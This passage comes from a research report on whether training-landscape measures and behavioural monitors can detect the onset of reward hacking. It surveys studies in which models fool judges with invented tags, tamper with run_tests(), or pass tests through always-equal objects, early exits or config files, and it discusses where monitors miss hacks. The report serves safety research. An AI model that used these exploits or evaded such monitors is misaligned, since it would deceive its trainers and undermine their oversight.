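The estimates also took a lot of compute. Each one used five sampling chains of 6,000 steps, with 4,800 episodes per step, or 144 million episodes in total. That is more than seven times the number of attempts in all 325 training runs of Deng and colleagues, and an attempt by a language model takes much more compute than an episode in a small grid.

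### Does the free energy formula explain the sequence?

Elliott and colleagues present the staircases as support for their theory. The theory can also be tested more strictly by applying the formula for the switch point to their numbers. The switch point is where n/log n equals the rise in LLC divided by the fall in regret.

Based on the rules of the grid, regret at the main settings should be about 0.51 in phase 1, 0.37 in phase 2 and zero in phase 3. With these values and the November LLC estimates, phase 2 would overtake phase 1 in the posterior when n/log n is about 690, but phase 3 would overtake phase 2 at about 540. Phase 3 would therefore overtake phase 1 directly, at about 580, and phase 2 would never hold most of the posterior. However, 23 of the 25 training runs went through all three phases.

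The mismatch may come from large errors in the LLC estimates, from the smaller terms that the formula leaves out, or from a real difference between gradient training and a posterior. Whatever the cause, the staircases show that the LLC rises when regret falls, but not that the formula determines which policies appear.

The formula is better at predicting which settings make phase 2 less likely. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.6 or 0.7, the mouse always skipped phase 2 and went directly from random moves to seeking the cheese. With γ = 0.98 and α = 0.7, it skipped phase 2 in some runs. A higher γ reduces the penalty for wasted steps, so there is less to gain from moving to phase 2. A higher α means more episodes with randomly placed cheese, which increases the gain from moving to phase 3. Both changes should make skipping phase 2 more likely.

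The discount rate also affects how long phase 1 lasts. Suppose the mouse starts at the far end of the top row, ten cells from cheese in the corner. Moving up or left at random instead of going straight there costs it about 0.19 points on average if γ is 0.97, but only 0.09 if γ is 0.99. Elliott and colleagues fitted the number of gradient steps before the move to phase 2 with

steps = −180.2 + 687.9α + 15.1/(1 − γ).

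The fit explains 99.3% of the variation, with a worst error of 9.1%. For α = 0.4, it gives about 600 steps when γ is 0.97 and 1,600 when γ is 0.99. It describes completed runs and uses only the training settings. Like the simulator of Deng and colleagues, it accounts for the timing without landscape measurements.

In this fit, raising α by 0.1 delays the switch by about 69 steps. The free energy formula suggests that more random episodes should instead make the switch happen earlier, provided that the LLCs stay the same, because moving from phase 1 to phase 2 gains more when the cheese is in a random cell. At γ = 0.98, the gain is about 0.19 points for a random cell and about 0.07 for the corner, since a mouse that moves up or left at random usually misses cheese in the middle of the grid.

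A possible reason is that gradient training, unlike a posterior, has to pass through intermediate policies. If the mouse first learns to head for the corner and only later learns to pick up cheese on the way, the first step increases reward mainly in corner episodes, which are rarer when α is high. The timing of an exploit could differ from the formula's prediction in the same way.

### How close is this to reward hacking?

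The phase 2 policy resembles an exploit in that it pursues something that often accompanies reward instead of what earns it. But the mouse learns this policy first and then abandons it for the intended one, whereas an exploit that takes over replaces the intended policy after it has been learned. Such an exploit also lowers the true reward, but in the gridworld the proxy and the true reward are the same.

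This difference matters less to the theory than it seems to, because the free energy formula doesn't depend on whether a policy is intended. Suppose the designers had wanted the mouse to go to the corner and had mistakenly rewarded it for reaching the cheese. The training run would be the same, but the move from phase 2 to phase 3 would be the onset of an exploit. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that the LLC rises at the onset of exploits that are more complex than the intended policy and earn more reward.

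The gridworld provides little evidence about simple exploits such as a permissive run_tests(). It also doesn't require the agent to search for a rare exploit, because even a mouse that moves at random finds the cheese fairly often. The mouse's network starts untrained, whereas a language model already has many abilities that training can bring out with a small change.

Elliott and colleagues chose α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98 for their main measurements because these values gave the largest share of runs with two transitions. That choice is reasonable for studying what happens at a transition, but the resulting measurements can't show how often such transitions occur in reinforcement learning.

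### No direct test yet

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published study that tracks the LLC across the onset of reward hacking, in either a small agent or a language model. Researchers have both halves of such a study but have not combined them.

Studies of the onset of reward hacking have so far relied on behaviour. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* reproduces six kinds of reward hacking and identifies when each begins. The timing varies a lot with the bias that the researchers build into the reward, which the paper links to how closely the bias is entangled with the task. Work on the LLC has mostly concerned supervised learning. Ji and colleagues list applications to small transformers, Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and a reward model with 9 billion, but none to a language model that is learning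 to hack its reward.

The reward model in that list is the closest to this report's subject. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained it on about 74,500 pairs of answers, each labelled with the better answer. Like many reward models, it favoured long and heavily formatted answers. It chose correctly only 42% of the time when the correct answer was plainer than the wrong one. The researchers sampled parameters around the trained model, much like in an LLC estimate, and recorded how the loss on each training pair varied with the loss on test pairs. They used this to calculate how to weight each training pair to reduce the bias, then trained the model again.

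Accuracy rose to 57% on the difficult pairs but fell from 88% to 74% on pairs in which style favoured the correct answer, so overall accuracy hardly changed. The new weights also made the model much worse at preferring helpful answers to needless refusals. Wang and colleagues traced most of this decline to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal, and restoring the normal weight of those pairs reversed about two-thirds of it. This is good evidence that sampling around a model with billions of parameters can provide usable information about what it has learned. But the work concerns flaws in a proxy reward, not the moment when a policy starts to exploit them.

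Without a direct test, we can't say whether the LLC rises, falls or stays the same when a language model begins to hack, or whether any change comes before the hacks.

A useful study would save checkpoints every few steps around the onset and estimate the LLC of each, using the same proxy regret and the same problems throughout. It would also need matching runs with the loophole closed, to show how the LLC changes when the model only gets better at the task. The easiest version to run could use the gridworld itself, adding a second object that gives more reward than the cheese but that the designers don't want the mouse to visit. The object should be hard to reach by chance. Researchers could then calculate the proxy regret and the true regret exactly at every checkpoint.

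## Do other measures of the landscape change when exploitation begins?

In at least one experiment, the gradient norm changes when exploitation begins. It measures how steeply the expected proxy reward changes with the parameters, and recording it takes almost no extra compute because training already computes the gradient. Other candidate measures track how a model's errors on different problems rise and fall together, or how the model would respond to a change in its training data. Some of these might distinguish an exploit from real improvement, which the LLC alone probably can't.

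### A steeper slope when a model fools its judge

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) found in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the gradient norm rose as reward hacking began. They trained a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters on school mathematics problems, using a language model three times as large to score each answer from 1 to 5. The judge had the right answer, but the trained model learned to inflate its scores with surplus brackets and invented HTML tags. The scores climbed sharply, while accuracy on test problems peaked early and then collapsed.

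This is probably the closest anyone has come to measuring the landscape at the onset of reward hacking in a language model. But the two-behaviour policy from earlier would show the same rise without any phase transition. Its slope is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of attempts that are exploits, so it peaks when half of the attempts are exploits and then falls. A model that suddenly learned to solve the problems honestly would produce the same rise and fall.

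Another experiment by Ackermann and colleagues suggests that this difficulty is real. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts, with a penalty for moving away from a reference model, and replaced the reference with the current model at regular intervals. After each replacement, the gradient norm spiked while the reward rose quickly. These runs ended with better summaries, so an alarm based on the gradient norm alone would have gone off repeatedly during useful training.

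### From a flat optimum to an accurate reward

Ackermann and colleagues have a theoretical reason to expect the gradient norm to matter. They argue that reward hacking often means reaching a sharp maximum of the proxy reward, where a small change in the parameters greatly reduces that reward.

1. Penalising the gradient norm during training favours flat maxima, as earlier work on supervised learning found.
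2. At a flat maximum, similar answers rarely get very different proxy rewards. The proof assumes that the policy's answers follow a bell curve of fixed width around a mean answer, and that the proxy varies smoothly from one answer to the next.
3. If the true reward can't change much between similar answers, a large gap in their proxy rewards must be a mistake by the proxy.

The third step comes with a formula. Call two answers similar if the distance between them is at most δ, and let P be the probability that two sampled answers are similar but differ in proxy reward by more than K. If the true reward changes by at most L per unit of distance, the proxy's loss in predicting which answer people prefer exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

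2(σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² P,

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and K is greater than Lδ. With K = 2, Lδ = 0.5 and P = 10%, this is about 0.013. A proxy that guesses at random has a loss of 0.69, so the guaranteed error is small. The formula also works in only one direction. Sharpness implies that the proxy makes mistakes, but flatness doesn't imply that it is accurate.

Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions don't fit language models well. Text is not continuous or normally distributed, and there is no obvious way to measure the distance between two answers. In mathematics, changing one digit can turn a correct answer into a wrong one, so the true reward may differ sharply between answers that look almost identical.

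Their measurements still give the idea some support. In a summarisation run with the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, they perturbed the parameters in 32 random ways at each checkpoint and recorded the largest drop in expected reward as a measure of sharpness. In each interval between replacements, sharpness and the gradient norm both fell once the reward had levelled off. The reward model also became more accurate on the policy's own answers, judged against a larger reward model that stood in for the true reward.

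Changing the gradient norm is a stronger test than watching it. Ackermann and colleagues compute the gradient at the current parameters and again after a short step along that gradient. They use the difference to find a parameter change that makes the gradient smaller, and add this correction to the ordinary update. The table compares the results with those of a standard KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to its starting point. The figures for instruction following are win rates against reference answers, and the others are accuracies.

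| Task and model size | No regularisation | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, model as judge, 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Mathematics, model as judge, 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| Mathematics, automatic check, 0.5B | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Mathematics, automatic check, 1.5B | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Instruction following, 0.5B | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
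| Instruction following, 3B | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |

The 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 37.5% of the mathematics problems before training, so training against the judge without regularisation destroyed almost all of its ability to solve them. Gradient regularisation prevented this and added little computing time. In a related experiment, it lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the answers took 7.4 seconds. The method also helped when an automatic check scored the answers, where there was much less to exploit, so some of its benefit may come from more stable training.

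Ackermann and colleagues admit that a proxy could have maxima that are flat but wrong. Their method might then encourage reward hacking, and the gradient norm would be misleading. They know of no proxy reward like this, but the run_tests() loophole seems to create one. Many versions of the fake function work equally well, so small changes to the parameters of a policy that always tampers should barely reduce its proxy reward.

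### How an exploit can be both sharp and simple

Work on image generation also links exploits to sharpness. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, to score highly on a reward model, and tracked how sensitive the reward model's scores were to small changes in the images. Higher sensitivity correlated with lower human preference, as estimated by two other preference models (−0.80 with one and −0.67 with the other). Two quantities that both drift during training will correlate strongly whatever the cause, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

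An exploit can be sharp and still be simple, in the sense of having a low LLC. Sharpness, like the Hessian's trace, depends mostly on the steepest directions, while the LLC depends on how many directions are steep. The table shows two invented solutions in a network with 100 parameters.

| Solution | Excess loss | Total curvature | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | 10,000w₁² | 20,000 | 0.5 |
| Intended solution | w₁² + w₂² + … + w₁₀₀² | 200 | 50 |

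The exploit fails if one parameter moves slightly, but the other 99 can take any value. On average, a random displacement of a given length raises the exploit's loss 100 times as much as the intended solution's. The exploit would therefore be 100 times sharper than the intended solution by sharpness measurements, but 100 times simpler by the LLC.

The claims can also refer to different spaces, such as outputs and parameters. For example, only one odd string of brackets might fool a judge, so that changing a single character loses the reward, but many parameter settings may produce that string. The onset of such an exploit could raise the curvature and lower the LLC at the same time, so measuring only one might lead to the wrong conclusion about the other.

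### A disputed transition in fine-tuning

Researchers have claimed to see a transition in a closely related case called emergent misalignment. A model fine-tuned on bad examples from one narrow area, such as risky financial advice, can begin to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. This resembles the broader misbehaviour that MacDiarmid and colleagues saw when their model learned to hack.

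In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce a sharp transition that Turner and colleagues had reported in 2025. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. Training changed only an adapter, a small set of weights added to the frozen model. In the simplest version, each adapted weight matrix changes by the product of two vectors, which makes the adapter's path through training easy to follow. At each step, Rao and colleagues compared the adapter's position with its positions five steps before and after, to see whether its path had turned.

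The path turned sharply near step 200 of the first phase, but the turn didn't coincide with the rise in harmful answers. In later phases, the path turned many times, whether the model was getting better or worse. The gradient norm also spiked once near step 200, but Rao and colleagues consider the spike spurious. They conclude that neither signal reliably marks the onset.

This weakens the claim of a transition without refuting it. Rao and colleagues tested one model, and they appear to compare the turn in the simplest adapter with harmful answers from a model with a larger adapter. Their experiment also shows that a sudden change can easily be misleading. At first, the model seemed to recover after only 40 good examples and then to resist further bad training. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, the model could become misaligned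 again.

Other evidence suggests gradual change. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that misalignment mostly rose with the logarithm of the fall in training loss. It also found no sign that different learning schedules led to meaningfully different minima. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) examined seven fine-tuning runs that produced emergent misalignment. On average, the models had learned 93% of the narrow skill, writing insecure code, by the last checkpoint before the misalignment appeared, which fell between steps 8 and 36 of a 40-step run.

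Misalignment can grow smoothly and still appear late in training. If it rises linearly as the logarithm of the loss falls, a drop in loss from 0.02 to 0.01 adds as much misalignment as a drop from 0.4 to 0.2. A model could master the skill early and keep halving its small remaining loss, while misalignment rose smoothly until it passed the threshold for detection. The gradient norm tends to be largest while the loss is falling fastest, so it could peak well before anyone noticed the change in behaviour.

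### Critical slowing down

Ecologists and climate scientists already look for the flattening that precedes a second-order transition. When a system at the bottom of a valley with curvature h gets a small push, its displacement shrinks as exp(−ht), so the recovery time is proportional to 1/h. Under constant random noise, the variance of its position is also proportional to 1/h. If the valley gradually flattens from h = 1 to h = 0.01, both the recovery time and the variance increase 100-fold. The slower recovery, called critical slowing down, makes successive measurements more alike, so rising autocorrelation (the correlation between one measurement and the next) is a standard warning sign.

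Whether a warning appears can depend on which quantity is measured. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) analyses a system with a position and a velocity. Near the tipping point, the autocorrelation of the position approaches 1, while the autocorrelation of the velocity approaches a lower value set by friction and gives no warning. When friction is strong, the position's autocorrelation is always close to 1, so its rise is hard to see. Training algorithms with momentum resemble this system, with the parameters as position and the updates as velocity. Monitoring only the updates could therefore miss a warning that is visible in the parameters.

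Hennick and Corlouer (2026), in *From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, adapt the idea to neural networks. They choose a set of test examples, called the probe set, and record the model's loss on each one over a sliding window of training steps. They then compute a covariance matrix from these losses to see which ones rise and fall together. The matrix's eigenvalues give the strength of each independent pattern of fluctuation. They call the variance of these eigenvalues the spectral heat capacity.

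Suppose the probe set has 100 examples whose losses fluctuate independently, each with variance 1. Every eigenvalue of their covariance matrix is then 1, and the spectral heat capacity is zero. If every pair of losses instead has a correlation of 0.5, one eigenvalue rises to 50.5, the others fall to 0.5, and the spectral heat capacity is about 25. Hennick and Corlouer reason that a new skill affects many examples at once, so their losses should begin to fluctuate together before the model performs the skill well.

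They prove that the measure gives early warning of second-order transitions, and they tested it on deep linear networks, induction heads, grokking and emergent misalignment. An explanatory post about the work, *early warning signals for capabilities during training*, reports success in essentially every setting without tuning. But almost all the tests were on known transitions, so they give little evidence about how often the measure would raise a false alarm. Rao and colleagues found no reproducible transition in one of the four cases.

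According to both the post and Lavie and colleagues, a first-order transition may give no warning. But the post describes a partial exception in deep linear networks, which first turn towards a new direction and only later move far along it. Between these two stages, the losses fluctuate together. There might be a similar gap between an exploit's first few successes and its takeover.

A reader of the post asked whether the measure would also rise when a model learns a skill gradually, and it probably would. In the two-behaviour policy, small random changes in the log-odds of exploiting affect every problem at once, causing variance proportional to p²(1 − p)². As the exploit rate rises from 1% to 10%, that variance grows about 83-fold, although the policy never leaves a valley. A steady improvement on all problems would have a similar effect unless someone removed the trend first.

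The length of the window also matters. With 100 examples and a window of 20 steps, sampling error alone gives a spectral heat capacity of about 5, even if the losses are independent. A longer window reduces this error, but the exploit in Prime Intellect's runs took about 20 steps to rise.

There appears to be no sound published test of critical slowing down before reward hacking. In *Reward Hacking Is a Phase Transition and We Can See It Coming*, Chauhan (2025) claims warnings 700 to 2,800 steps ahead with no false alarms. However, the signal is the autocorrelation of the hacking rate, so using it requires already being able to identify hacks. Chauhan's tables imply that the method caught six of eight onsets, and only one of three when training rewarded final answers alone, as is usual. The onsets run to step 8,000, but the training run that Chauhan describes as real lasted 50 steps, so the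 other figures probably come from a simulation.

### Measuring components and examples separately

For reinforcement learning, Elliott and colleagues propose estimating the LLC of individual components, such as layers, to detect internal structure that the policy's behaviour doesn't reveal. These estimates might show which part of a model changes when hacking begins. However, Ji and colleagues' results for Pythia-1B suggest that component estimates can mostly reflect changes in the whole model.

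Susceptibilities add information about the data. A susceptibility measures how some property of the model would respond if one training example counted slightly more. Let φ be the property, ℓ_z the loss on example z, and L the average loss. Giving z slightly more weight shifts the posterior towards parameter settings that do relatively well on z. To first order, the average of φ then changes in proportion to

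χ = −Cov[φ, ℓ_z − L],

where the covariance is taken over the posterior near the current model. Nobody has to retrain anything to estimate it. The same kind of sampling that gives an LLC estimate also gives the covariance, for every example at once.

For instance, let φ be the loss on test questions where the longer answer is wrong. Suppose sampled settings with a low loss on training pair z tend to have a high loss on those questions. Then the covariance is negative and χ is positive, so giving z more weight would strengthen the preference for length.

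In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) calculated susceptibilities for 780,000 short pieces of text in a 14-million-parameter language model, with one value per attention head. Pieces that follow similar patterns had similar values, and they formed 510 groups that people could interpret, such as the ends of sentences or exponents in formulas. About half of the groups matched features that an established method had found in a larger model. Earlier work that Gordon and colleagues describe found that susceptibilities to some patterns start small and grow quickly as the model develops structure to handle them, which is the behavior an early detector of exploits would need.

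Wang and colleagues ran the best practical test so far when they retrained a reward model. For φ they used the model's losses on test pairs, and they chose training weights that should raise the loss where style favoured the right answer and lower it where style favoured the wrong one. The susceptibilities behind these weights captured more than answer length, since the weights had a correlation of only −0.23 with how much longer the preferred answer was, and reweighting by length alone worked much worse.

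The same weights also reduced the bias in reward models with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters without being recalculated, and they partly worked in a different model family. This suggests that the weights reflect something about the data. However, when style favoured the wrong answer, accuracy rose from 30% to 66% on chat questions but stayed at 29% on code. Wang and colleagues also took the target from the benchmark they used to measure success, although they checked for side effects on another.

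*Patterning* applied the method to a choice similar to that between an intended solution and an exploit. Small transformers learned to classify strings of brackets from examples that two rules explain equally well. One rule checks whether the brackets are properly nested, while the other checks only whether there are equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The researchers used susceptibilities to find which examples affected the LLC of one solution more than that of the other. Retraining with different weights on those examples changed the proportion of networks that learned each rule.

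### Separating an exploit from ordinary learning

Measuring each problem separately can distinguish policies that look identical on average. Suppose a small parameter change raises the regret by 0.1 on average, both for an honest policy and for one that tampers with run_tests(). Their LLC estimates would be the same. But a change that damages the honest policy might spoil its solutions to a few problems, whereas one that damages the tampering code would raise the regret on every problem. The covariances between problems would therefore be much larger for the tampering policy.

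This signal could still be wrong, because a model that learns an honest skill, such as formatting its code correctly, may also improve on every problem at once. A better test would use copies of the problems with the loophole closed. While the model is learning honestly, giving more weight to an ordinary problem should reduce the regret on the closed copies. Once the model relies on tampering, the same change should leave that regret unchanged or increase it. The susceptibility would then move from negative to zero or positive at the onset, but nobody has tested this prediction.

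Moya and colleagues proved that in some cases a monitor needs information about the true reward, which closed copies supply. But anyone who has closed copies can also run the model on them and count its failures, which takes much less work than measuring susceptibilities. Susceptibilities would be worth the extra work if they changed before the failures became common, or if they identified the training problems that taught the model the exploit.

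Methods that need less computation examine individual answers. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) calculates how each answer would change a small set of added weights, compresses the result into a short vector, and groups similar vectors. People inspect a few answers from each group and label the whole group accordingly. The method relies on hacks and honest answers changing the parameters in different directions, and it doesn't require sampling around the checkpoint.

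Some internal measures barely change when a model learns to hack. *From Rebound to Remedy* extracted directions in the model's internal activity that represent three concepts, including taking shortcuts. After reinforcement learning, each direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with the original, whether or not the model had been able to hack. Three directions are a small sample, but the result is consistent with the model using its existing concepts in a new way. If hacking usually begins this way, a search for large internal reorganisations may find nothing.

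## What does this imply for monitoring training?

An alarm for reward hacking is useful if it goes off early enough to act on, doesn't go off while the model is learning the intended task, rarely misses an onset, uses little compute compared with training, and helps engineers see what the model is doing. Nobody has tested an LLC alarm against reward hacking, but the gridworld figures give a rough idea of how well one might perform.

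### A worked example from the gridworld

The LLC estimates of Elliott and colleagues averaged about 126 in phase 2, when the mouse heads for the corner, and about 329 in phase 3, when it heads for the cheese, with standard deviations of 47 and 85. Suppose an alarm goes off whenever an estimate exceeds a fixed threshold T, and treat both sets of estimates as normally distributed. The alarm makes both kinds of error equally often when T is the same number of standard deviations from each mean:

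(T − 126)/47 = (329 − T)/85.

This gives T ≈ 198. The alarm goes off wrongly at about 6% of checks in phase 2 and stays silent at about 6% of checks in phase 3. A run with 200 checks in phase 2, or roughly one per step in an average run of Deng and colleagues' larger model, would produce about 13 false alarms on average. Raising the threshold to about 247 would cut that average to one, but the alarm would miss 17% of phase 3 checks. At 144 million episodes per estimate, the 200 checks would take almost 29 billion episodes.

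The false alarms would probably cluster in a few runs, because part of the variation comes from differences between runs. If one run's phase 2 estimates happen to centre on 198, the alarm goes off at half of its checks. Comparing each estimate with earlier ones from the same run avoids this. If each run has a constant offset that accounts for half of the variance in phase 2, removing it leaves standard deviations of about 33 and 78 and lowers the error rate to 3.5%, so 200 checks produce about seven false alarms. Requiring two high estimates in a row would reduce that to about one false alarm in four runs of that length if the remaining errors were independent, but successive estimates are correlated, so the real improvement would be smaller. Looking for changes within a run also avoids having to know in advance what LLC to expect from a new model on a new task.

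Even a perfect change detector would respond when a model learns the intended task. In the gridworld example, the move from phase 2 to phase 3 is the mouse learning to do the task as intended, so an alarm meant to catch reward hacking would be wrong to go off there. A language model may make many such gains in one run. The alarm could also miss a simple exploit, which should lower the LLC. The gridworld gives no evidence of a usable signal before a transition.

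### Asking the model about known hacks

The best evidence for advance warning comes from a method that doesn't use geometry. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 coding model on programming problems, using an incomplete set of tests as the proxy reward. The tests had loopholes that let a program pass by returning an object that counts as equal to anything, exiting early, or interfering through a configuration file. A complete set of tests supplied the true reward, which training didn't use.

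Beigi and colleagues looked for an ability they call PRIME. It has three parts: judging whether a solution is correct, predicting whether the proxy tests will accept it, and working out how a wrong solution could pass. At each checkpoint, they showed the model a fixed set of solutions without scores and asked it a question about each part. Two other language models graded its answers from 0 to 5.

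The three parts developed in order. Judgements of correctness passed a common threshold at about step 27, predictions about the tests at step 47, and reasoning about exploits at step 103. Hacking reached a quarter of all attempts, and stayed there for two evaluations in a row, at about step 164. (This is a lower bar for onset than the half used by Deng and colleagues.)

To forecast hacking, Beigi and colleagues combined the three parts into one score, the share of known hacks on which the model's answers earned at least 4 for every part. The score passed 0.35 near step 124, about 40 steps before sustained hacking. It also added predictive information beyond the current hacking rate. Among checkpoints where fewer than 5% of attempts were hacks, the hacking rate 20 steps later was 5% for those with a low score and 37% for those with a high score.

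The result is promising, but the lead time is less certain than it looks. Beigi and colleagues call the 0.35 threshold descriptive, and a real alarm would need one fixed in advance. The earliest of the three parts is also not specific to hacking, since a model that learns to program honestly should get better at judging correctness. The true pass rate had already peaked, at 49% near step 100, before it collapsed to 12%. A team tracking that rate might have had a similar warning, although it would have needed some time to confirm the decline.

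A high score also doesn't mean that the model is hacking or about to hack. At about step 180, Beigi and colleagues made a copy of the model and switched its training to the true reward. Hacks fell from 40% of attempts to 6% within 20 steps, while the score stayed at about 0.73. An alarm based on the score would have kept going off while the model behaved well. There was still a risk, however. When the researchers brought back the flawed tests after 80 steps, hacking returned to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. The score seems to measure the ability to exploit the tests, which the model kept even when doing so no longer earned reward.

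Beigi and colleagues found the same three parts in the model's internal activity, each a few steps before it appeared in the model's answers. However, they derived the directions that represent each part from a checkpoint at step 200, after hacking had taken hold. To use these directions as a warning, a team would have to get them from an earlier run and hope they carry over to the new one. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* also reads internal activity, but it looks for signs of hacking while a model writes a single answer, and reports that these signs often appear early in the model's reasoning.

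### Estimating hacks that are too rare to see

If a model hacks once in a million attempts, reading a few thousand will almost certainly turn up no hacks. EleutherAI tried to use importance sampling to estimate such low rates on its set of hackable coding problems. The method has four steps.

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on problems paired with hacks, leaving out any reasoning.
2. Let the copy reason about a problem, and keep the first few words of its reasoning.
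3. Have the original model continue from those words, and record whether it hacks.
4. Weight each hack by the probability of the opening words under the original model, divided by their probability under the copy.

Suppose the copy begins with a certain phrase in one of every 10 attempts, and the original model in one of every 100,000. Each hack that follows this phrase gets a weight of 1/10,000. If the phrase leads to a hack half the time, these hacks add five in a million to the estimated hacking rate. Ordinary sampling would take about 200,000 attempts to find one such hack.

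The method's estimates were far too low early in training. At the first checkpoint, it gave a rate of three in a billion, while ordinary sampling gave about three in 10,000. The two were much closer later in training, though some of the method's late estimates exceeded 100%, which is impossible.

EleutherAI traced the early errors to how the first hacks arose. At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of the hacks came from reasoning that contained no words such as "exploit", "cheat" or "bypass". The model had reasoned normally and happened to write code that passed for the wrong reason. By checkpoint 44, the share of such hacks had fallen to 16.7%. The method starts the model off with reasoning about exploits, so it misses the accidental hacks that dominate at first. A monitor that searches a model's reasoning for bad intentions could also miss them. Beigi and colleagues saw a similar shift when their model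 assessed known hacks. It defended 82% of them as correct solutions at step 40, but only 14% at step 200.

The trend in the estimates may still be informative. EleutherAI fitted a slope to the first few estimates for each type of exploit and used it to predict whether the model would eventually use that exploit in more than 10% of attempts. The predictions had an AUROC of 0.90 with the earliest cut-off and 1.00 with the next. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one.

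The prediction task was too easy, as EleutherAI acknowledges. There were six positive and ten negative cases, but eight of the negatives came from models with no training on exploits. Only 12 of the 60 possible comparisons were between an exploit that the model learned and one that it didn't learn in the same training run. The individual estimates were also erratic, since they fell a thousandfold between checkpoints 6 and 15 while the measured rate rose from 0.30% to 0.45%. The model also learned from examples of hacks rather than by reinforcement learning, so the experiment doesn't show that the trend would predict an onset in the usual setting.

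### Testing detectors on runs with a known onset

It is hard to tell whether a detector is early or late without knowing when hacking began. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* addresses this with CHERRL, an environment with a flaw deliberately built into the reward. One language model scores each answer against a list of criteria, and a second judge adds a bonus whenever the answer has a chosen feature, such as praising itself or using particular words. Recording the score and the bonus separately lets the researchers date the onset of hacking. Six of the eight combinations of task and feature led to hacking, which began between steps 68 and 478.

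The researchers then gave several detectors the training logs without the separate rewards. The best was an agent that compares early and late answers, guesses what shortcut the model has learned, and narrows down when it began. Its onset estimates were off by 20 steps on average, but by at most seven in four of the six runs. Two simpler monitors, which used a fixed procedure to judge answers step by step, missed three of the six onsets. This is good evidence that comparing answers over time helps. But the agent searched complete logs after training, and all six runs contained hacking, so these results provide little evidence about live detection or false alarms.

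CHERRL would also be well suited to testing the LLC. Researchers could save checkpoints around each known onset and use the two combinations that never led to hacking as controls. The main obstacle would be the amount of compute required, because a judge with 27 billion parameters would have to score every attempt used in each estimate.

Pan and colleagues proposed an earlier test, called Polynomaly, in which a detector is given one trusted policy and classifies other policies as acceptable or not. Their detectors compare the probabilities that the trusted policy and the policy being tested give to each action in the same situations. One detector used the average difference over an attempt, and another used the range between the smallest and largest differences. On a traffic task where the proxy underweights lane changes, the average had an AUROC of 89%. On the COVID task, the average had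 45%, which is worse than chance, while the range had 88%. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one of the five tasks.

These figures come from 10 to 23 policies per task. The COVID task has six bad policies and seven acceptable ones, so ranking one more pair correctly raises the AUROC by 2.4 points. More importantly, these detectors have the same weakness as the LLC. A policy can differ from the trusted one because it is worse or because it is better, and distance alone doesn't distinguish the two cases. The policies were also separately trained networks of different sizes, so the test doesn't measure how quickly a detector would detect an onset within a training run.

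### A warning model with many false alarms

*When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, June 2026), a study of small language models, shows how misleading a good AUROC can be when failures are rare. Abahana compared each model's answers to the same prompts at successive checkpoints and counted an answer as reward hacking if its score from a learned reward model rose while its score from a separate judge fell. Abahana then trained a simple statistical model to predict these cases from measurements at the earlier checkpoint, such as the scores, the answer's length and how far the policy had moved from its starting point.

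The AUROC was 0.82. In the test set of 576 cases, the reported rates work out to 30 correct warnings, eight misses and 150 false alarms. Abahana split the cases at random, so the same prompts and training runs appeared in both the training and test sets, and performance on a new run could be worse.

Some of the apparent success may come from noise in the scores. An answer with an unusually high judge score is likely to get a lower one next time, even if nothing has changed. Earlier scores can therefore help predict a fall even if they are unrelated to hacking. The counts from the setting with the most hacking are consistent with this explanation. Among the 120 cases where both scores clearly moved, the reward model's score rose and the judge's fell in 37, the reverse happened in 30, both rose in 26, and both fell in 27. If the two scores moved independently, each count would be about 30.

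Abahana's more useful finding is that average scores can hide reward hacking. In 3 of 12 settings, the averages showed no hacking at any checkpoint, although the results for some individual prompts did. An engineer who keeps results for each prompt can notice an exploit that works on only a few prompts.

### Reading what the model writes

Reading a model's attempts is a strong way to detect an exploit that is visible in the text. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested how well ordinary language models, with no special training, could identify reward hacking in 5,021 transcripts from six public datasets. The best model had an AUROC of 0.962. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did almost as well and wrongly flagged only 2.2% of the honest transcripts.

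Suppose a training step has 256 attempts, as in the LeetCode runs, and a reader flags 2.2% of honest attempts and 85% of hacks. With no hacking, it flags about six attempts per step, give or take two. If 10% of attempts are hacks, it flags about 27, which is easy to notice in a single step. If only 1% are hacks, it flags about eight, which is hard to tell apart from no hacking in a single step. Over 20 steps, however, 1% hacking would produce about 155 flags instead of 113, a difference of four standard deviations. A team could therefore notice hacking long before it reached half of the attempts, provided that the rate of false flags stays constant as the model's style changes.

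This kind of monitoring worked less well on longer tasks. On two datasets in which models use tools over many turns, the four strongest readers caught hacks at a rate 25 to 28 percentage points lower than on the other datasets. Quan and colleagues point out that these two datasets differ from the others in several ways, so task length may not be the cause.

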